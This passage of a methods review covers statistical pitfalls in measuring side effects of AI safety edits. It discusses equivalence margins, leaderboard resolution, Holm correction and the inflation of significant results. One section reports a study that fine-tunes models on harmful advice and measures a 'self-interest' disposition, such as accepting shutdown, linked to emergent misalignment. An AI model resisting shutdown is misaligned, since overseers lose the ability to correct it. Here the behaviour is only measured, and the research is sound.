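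Researchers can run a similar check before testing any model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) simulated its main statistics once with no effect and once with an effect of known size. The simulations showed that one simple comparison would have produced a false result, so the paper replaced it.

### Known doses of harmful training

Kaplan's follow-up study applies the same design to dispositions, such as whether a model accepts being shut down. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of harmful answers from 0% to 100%. His main baseline is a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, which separates the effect of harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself. The test of self-interest has 30 questions, each in six wordings. Kaplan resampled whole questions to calculate the intervals, and in some comparisons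 the correlation between wordings tripled the variance.

Every model answered each question twice. Across 40 versions and three tests, the two sets of answers differed significantly in 3 of 120 comparisons, fewer than the roughly six expected by chance. If the comparisons are independent, the true false-alarm rate is probably between 0.5% and 7%.

These null runs don't cover every source of error. When Kaplan ran the same unmodified Qwen on a different server, its self-interest score was significantly lower, by 2.8 points (interval −5.6 to −0.3). The difference nearly disappeared after he excluded replies that took no clear position.

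The positive control worked. With reasoning turned on, training on entirely harmful advice lowered the self-interest score by 12.1 points, and a second training run gave a similar result. The smallest detectable change was about 3 points on this test, but about 15 points on a set of 35 harmful requests.

For comparisons that showed no significant change, Kaplan reports the narrowest equivalence margin each would pass. He uses ±5 points as a reference but acknowledges that, unlike in his earlier study, he didn't fix it before taking the measurements. The narrowest margin is still useful because readers can compare it with their own.

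| Self-interest comparison | Change (points) | 90% interval (points) | Narrowest margin passed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful vs 0% | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | 2.9 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% harmful vs 0% | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | 9.2 |
| Llama, 0% harmful vs unmodified | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | 8.6 |

None of these changes is significant, but only the first is within ±5 points. The second is probably a real loss, because the same model's score fell by 15.0 points when half the training answers were harmful.

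The first result also shows that an equivalence test in one setting proves little about others. With reasoning turned off, the same model, trained on 75% harmful answers, scored 30.4 points lower than the one trained on correct advice. A ceiling effect explains part of the difference between settings, since reasoning raised the model trained on correct advice to about 97%. But Kaplan notes that a ceiling can't account for a 30-point gap, so reasoning must also have kept much of the change out of the answers. A developer who tests an edited model only with reasoning turned on can therefore claim equivalence only for that setting.

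## How often reported side effects exceed noise

No one appears to have published a count of how many side effects reported after safety edits are larger than chance would produce. The closest audits are of leaderboards, which rank different models rather than compare a model with its edited copy.

### Leaderboard gaps and the resolution ratio

Kotawala examined 40 comparisons from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They cover every pairing of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. For each pair, Kotawala calculated N*, the number of questions needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power, and divided the actual number of questions N by it:

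q = N / N*

This is the resolution ratio, and a gap counts as resolved if q is at least 1. At N* questions the observed gap would equal 2.8 standard errors, and standard errors shrink with the square root of N, so

q = ( gap / (2.8 × SE) )²

A gap must therefore be at least 2.8 standard errors from zero to count as resolved, but only 1.96 to count as significant. The HellaSwag gap between Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B is barely significant, with a p-value of 0.049, and its q is about one half.

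By this standard, 11 of the 40 gaps were unresolved: all seven gaps of up to 2 points, four of the ten between 2 and 5 points, and none of the larger ones. A Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons raised the count to 14. Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single pair, q is only another way of writing the test statistic. Some unresolved gaps pass an ordinary significance test, so "unresolved" doesn't mean "due to chance".

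Among the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours were unresolved. When Kotawala allowed for clustering by subject, the number rose to 6. The models ranked fourth and fifth, for example, differ by 6.6 points, which 432 questions would be enough to detect if the questions were independent. But the gap is concentrated in particular subjects. With about 859 questions per subject, a correlation of only 0.036 within subjects gives a design effect of 31.5, which raises the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the 12,032 in the test. This correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a wider range, so it is unnecessary for someone who cares only about those 14.

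Most reported side effects are smaller than 5 points, and leaderboard gaps of that size often cannot be distinguished from noise. However, an edited model's answers usually match the original's more closely than two leaderboard models' answers match each other, and closer agreement makes a gap detectable with fewer questions. On MMLU-Pro, the second and third models differ by 1.73 points and their answers have a correlation of 0.93, so 778 questions are enough to detect the gap. The fifth and sixth models differ by 1.88 points, but detecting that gap takes 5,786 questions because the correlation is only 0.45. Leaderboard audits therefore probably overstate how often a side effect of a given size would be indistinguishable from noise, provided the researcher has the item-level results.

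### What published error bars leave out

The usual standard errors, calculated from the items alone, leave out variation due to the evaluator's choice of prompt and of the language model that grades the responses. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, for ratings of safety and political ideology, these standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than ones that included that variation.

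Most of the extra uncertainty came from the judges that graded responses. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, three terms related to the choice of judge made up 73% of the variance. On MMLU, which uses an answer key instead of a judge, prompt wording contributed only 2.7%. That figure excludes one prompt that didn't tell models to answer with a letter, which led to many cut-off responses. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised prompt wording's share to 70%.

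These figures don't apply directly to a comparison before and after an edit. If the same judge grades both versions, its general strictness cancels out, but any bias toward a particular style remains. A judge that scores long answers higher could therefore favor an edit that only makes answers longer. This makes Messing's correction most relevant to side effects that a judge scores, and least relevant to multiple-choice tests with a fixed format.

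Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Its leaderboard intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), the intervals separated none of the pairs.

Many papers report no error bars. Bean and colleagues reviewed papers that introduced benchmarks at major conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. This is only indirect evidence about safety papers. The figure is also approximate, because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

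Some definitions of the safety tax ignore noise. Sun and colleagues define it as any drop in reasoning performance from the original model. Applied to measured scores, that definition will make an edit with no effect appear to impose a tax about half the time. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which assumes an answer to whether safety training causes a loss, the question researchers are trying to settle.

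*Mind the GAP* (2026), which tests whether models that are safe in text are also safe when they use tools, is an example of better practice. It states that it could detect differences of 10 to 13 points, and it corrects for 18 planned comparisons. It also warns that its test treats repeated runs of the same scenario as independent.

### A tally of 57 comparisons

This small count covers 57 comparisons from the eight papers discussed in the earlier sections. Each compares one model's scores on one test before and after a safety edit. Fifteen come from *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, March 2026). A gain means a higher score after the edit, whether the edit added a safety behaviour or removed one.

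The rule is the same for every paper, at the 5% level:

- A change is beyond noise if it is significant even with the unpaired standard error, which requires only the two averages and the number of items.
- A change is within noise if it is not significant even when only 5% of answers flipped, which gives a paired standard error of √(0.05/N).
- Any other change is undecidable, because the verdict depends on how many answers flipped and the paper doesn't give that number.

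We judged all 15 comparisons from Kim and colleagues using their published standard errors, which allow for pairing. The normal approximation is poor for the 30 AIME problems, so there we used the full range of exact p-values from McNemar's test instead of the unpaired calculation. Where a paper doesn't give the length of its MMLU test, we assumed it used the full 14,000 questions.

| Source | Gains: beyond / undecidable / within | Losses: beyond / undecidable / within |
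|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, March | 1 / 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 / 7 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0 / 0 / 4 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| Jiang and colleagues, four tests | 1 / 2 / 1 | 0 / 2 / 1 |
| Huang and colleagues | none | 5 / 3 / 2 |
| Sun and colleagues | 1 / 1 / 6 | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Yang and colleagues | none | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| RMU unlearning, MMLU | none | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| PSYCHOSAFE fine-tuning | 0 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
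| Total | 3 / 3 / 19 | 9 / 9 / 12 |

Two other scores did not change. Three of the 25 gains and 9 of the 30 losses exceed noise. The next table shows how these counts depend on the assumed share of flipped answers.

| Standard error | Significant gains (of 25) | Significant losses (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 3 | 9 |
| Paired, 20% of answers flipped | 5 | 13 |
| Paired, 10% flipped | 6 | 16 |
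| Paired, 5% flipped | 6 | 18 |

None of the three clear gains is good evidence of a side benefit. Llama-3-8B's 17.1-point rise on factual questions after the refusal edit is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. R1-7B's 40 extra HumanEval problems probably reflect an original score that was too low. Sun and colleagues' 7B model gained 1.79 points on MMLU, but its training included mathematics and general problems as well as safety prompts, so the safety prompts may not have caused the gain.

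The losses exceed noise more often. Four of the nine come from DirectRefusal, a dataset used to train models to stop reasoning after one sentence, and one comes from SafeChain. The other four are on MMLU. Among the undecidable losses, the 1-point fall after RMU is significant at all three paired rates, so it is very likely real, but the 0.39-point MMLU fall that Yang and colleagues reported is significant only at the lowest rate. Counts of the flips in each direction would settle all 12 undecidable changes.

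Chance alone would rarely put a change in the "beyond" column. The unpaired threshold is about 2.8 typical paired standard errors, so we would expect about 0.2 false alarms among the 40 changes outside the theory-of-mind paper. The ordinary threshold applies to 15 changes in that paper, so we would expect 0.75 false alarms among them, and one change exceeds the threshold.

These papers are a convenience sample, so the count doesn't estimate how common real side effects are. They are included because they were instructive and published enough detail, and one was designed to demonstrate a loss. Several comparisons share a model or a set of questions. "Beyond noise" refers only to noise from the choice of items and the randomness in answers. Nearly every edited model comes from a single training run, so a clear change describes that model and not necessarily the method.

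### Many benchmarks, one highlighted gain

A researcher who tests an edited model on five unrelated benchmarks has a 23% chance of at least one significant result even if the edit did nothing. With 20 benchmarks the chance is 64%. Holm's correction controls this risk. It sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

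Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose m₀ of the effects are truly zero. When the method first declares one of them significant, at least m₀ tests remain, counting that one, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ p-values for these effects falls below 0.05/m₀ is at most 5%. Bonferroni's correction gives the same guarantee but applies Holm's strictest threshold to every test.

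The correction changes a conclusion about the Llama-3-8B results in the March theory-of-mind paper. The p-values here come from the published changes and standard errors.

| Test | Change (points) | p-value | Holm threshold | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA, factual | +17.1 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.075 |
| MoToMQA, theory of mind | −8.6 | 0.17 | 0.0125 | 0.67 |
| MMLU | +3.3 | 0.31 | 0.017 | 0.92 |
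| SimpleToM | −2.8 | 0.35 | 0.025 | 0.92 |
| HI-ToM | −0.5 | 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.92 |

Each adjusted value is the p-value multiplied by the number of tests not yet passed, and is never lower than the adjusted value above it. The 17.1-point gain looks significant on its own, but it fails the first comparison, so the procedure stops there. *Bioalignment* (2026) applied the same correction to only two models, which it fine-tuned to look more favourably on biological systems.

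Retests of training methods show the same pattern. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran seven models that other teams had made by further training the 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1. Based on the spread over ten runs, three differed significantly from the original on AIME 2024 when each was tested separately. DeepScaleR and STILL-3 scored higher, and L1-Exact scored lower. Only DeepScaleR's gain remains significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons.

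Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 variants of direct preference optimisation on GSM8K, with five training runs each. The best variant beat the standard method by 4.1 points, but its p-value of 0.013 was above both the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0026 and the slightly looser Holm threshold. Li's conclusion that changes to the loss function bring "negligible gains" is too strong, because an experiment with five runs per variant and such a strict threshold could easily miss a gain of several points. Li's results on three general benchmarks are more informative about side effects. None of the main training methods moved the average score more than 0.29 points from that of the original 1.5-billion-parameter model.

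Correction doesn't help if a paper reports only its best result. Messing gives a formula for the resulting inflation. If K results have no true differences and each has a standard deviation of σ, the best will on average exceed the truth by

E[ max(Z₁, …, Z_K) ] × σ

where the Zs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The first factor is 1.16 for five results, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. By Wang's rule of thumb, a paired difference on a 200-item test has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The largest change among five such tests will therefore look like a gain of about 4 points, on average, after an edit that did nothing.

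Published runs match this formula closely. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists AIME 2024 scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model under 16 random seeds. The scores range from 18.3% to 36.7%, with an average of 28.4% and a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The formula predicts that the best of 16 scores will be 8.4 points above the average, and the actual best was 8.3 points above. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a training method for reasoning models, warns that a 3-point gain from a single run on a contest like AIME is "usually noise".

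Researchers can select results without meaning to. A team that expects its safety method to be harmless has more reason to check the scoring software when a score falls than when it rises. Researchers who set out to show a safety tax have the opposite incentive and may pay more attention to losses. Committing to a full list of benchmarks before training would guard against both biases.

### Why weak tests exaggerate what they find

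Even an honest paper with one benchmark can overstate an effect. Suppose an edit truly raises accuracy by 1 point, and the test has 1,000 items and a paired standard error of 1.6 points. Only a measured change of at least 3.1 points is significant, so every significant gain is at least three times too large. The average size of such a gain follows from the normal distribution:

average significant gain = δ + SE × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = 1.96 − δ/SE

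Here δ is the true effect, φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of a. The table gives the results for a true gain of 1 point on tests of two lengths.

| Items | Chance of a significant result | Average significant gain (points) | Share of significant results that are losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.8 | 5% |
| 14,000 | 66% | 1.2 | almost none |

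On the shorter test, the edit produces a significant result only one time in ten, and a significant gain looks almost four times as large as the true effect. About one significant result in twenty has the wrong sign. If researchers publish mainly significant results, the edit will seem to add nearly 4 points, and later studies will find a smaller gain. The same selection also exaggerates losses.

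A result that only just reaches significance on a small test is therefore a poor estimate of the effect's size. For example, R1-8B lost 17 MATH500 answers (3.4 points), which is about 2.1 standard errors, and its true loss may well be smaller. This hardly matters for s1.1-32B, which lost 214 answers on the same test after DirectRefusal, because a loss that large would be significant with or without luck.

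### The main source of noise in each case

The cases differed in which kind of noise mattered most, so no single tool would have corrected all of them.

| Case | Main obstacle | What changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind after a refusal edit | Few items, grouped into fewer stories | The minimum detectable effect, which reduced "intact" to "no collapse" |
| MMLU after a refusal edit | Unknown number of flipped answers | Random edits, which made one model of six stand out |
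| Reasoning after safety training | Variation between runs on 30 problems | Counting answers on each test, which moved the evidence from AIME to MATH500 |
| Unlearning | Variation between training runs, and local damage | A separate test of knowledge close to the deleted topic |
| Claims of a "slight" loss | No agreed size for an acceptable loss | An equivalence margin, which PSYCHOSAFE's MMLU loss exceeded |

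Training noise is the hardest to judge because most papers report only one training run. Even when training is repeated, a software fault can hide the noise. Li found one that had made supposedly independent runs identical, whatever their random seed. Identical scores across repeated runs should therefore prompt a check that the seed reached the training software.

Yuan (2026) designed the study in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* to address several of these problems together. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter model on preferences about company filings, which is not a safety edit, and repeated the training with eight seeds. Before the main run, Yuan set an equivalence margin of ±5 points for each of three tasks with 160 items. A task passed only if two 90% intervals, one based on the seeds and one based on the items, lay inside the margin and the results for at least seven of the eight seeds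 did too.

The task of extracting fields from a document passed, with an average change of −0.55 points. The score for choosing the right category for a request fell by about 30 points. The score for writing tool calls in a fixed format fell by 3.52 points. The seed-based interval for that change, calculated from the published spread between seeds, runs from −4.6 to −2.5, which is inside the margin. The item-based interval extended beyond the margin, so the task failed. A study that repeated the training but ignored the choice of items would have concluded that this ability was preserved.

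Yuan also found an apparent loss of accuracy that came mostly from the scoring rule. Partway through training, average accuracy on the document task was 61.6% under strict matching. Most of the answers marked wrong were correct but in a different form, such as "1" where the key had "Item 1". With a scoring rule that accepted both forms, accuracy was 98.8%.
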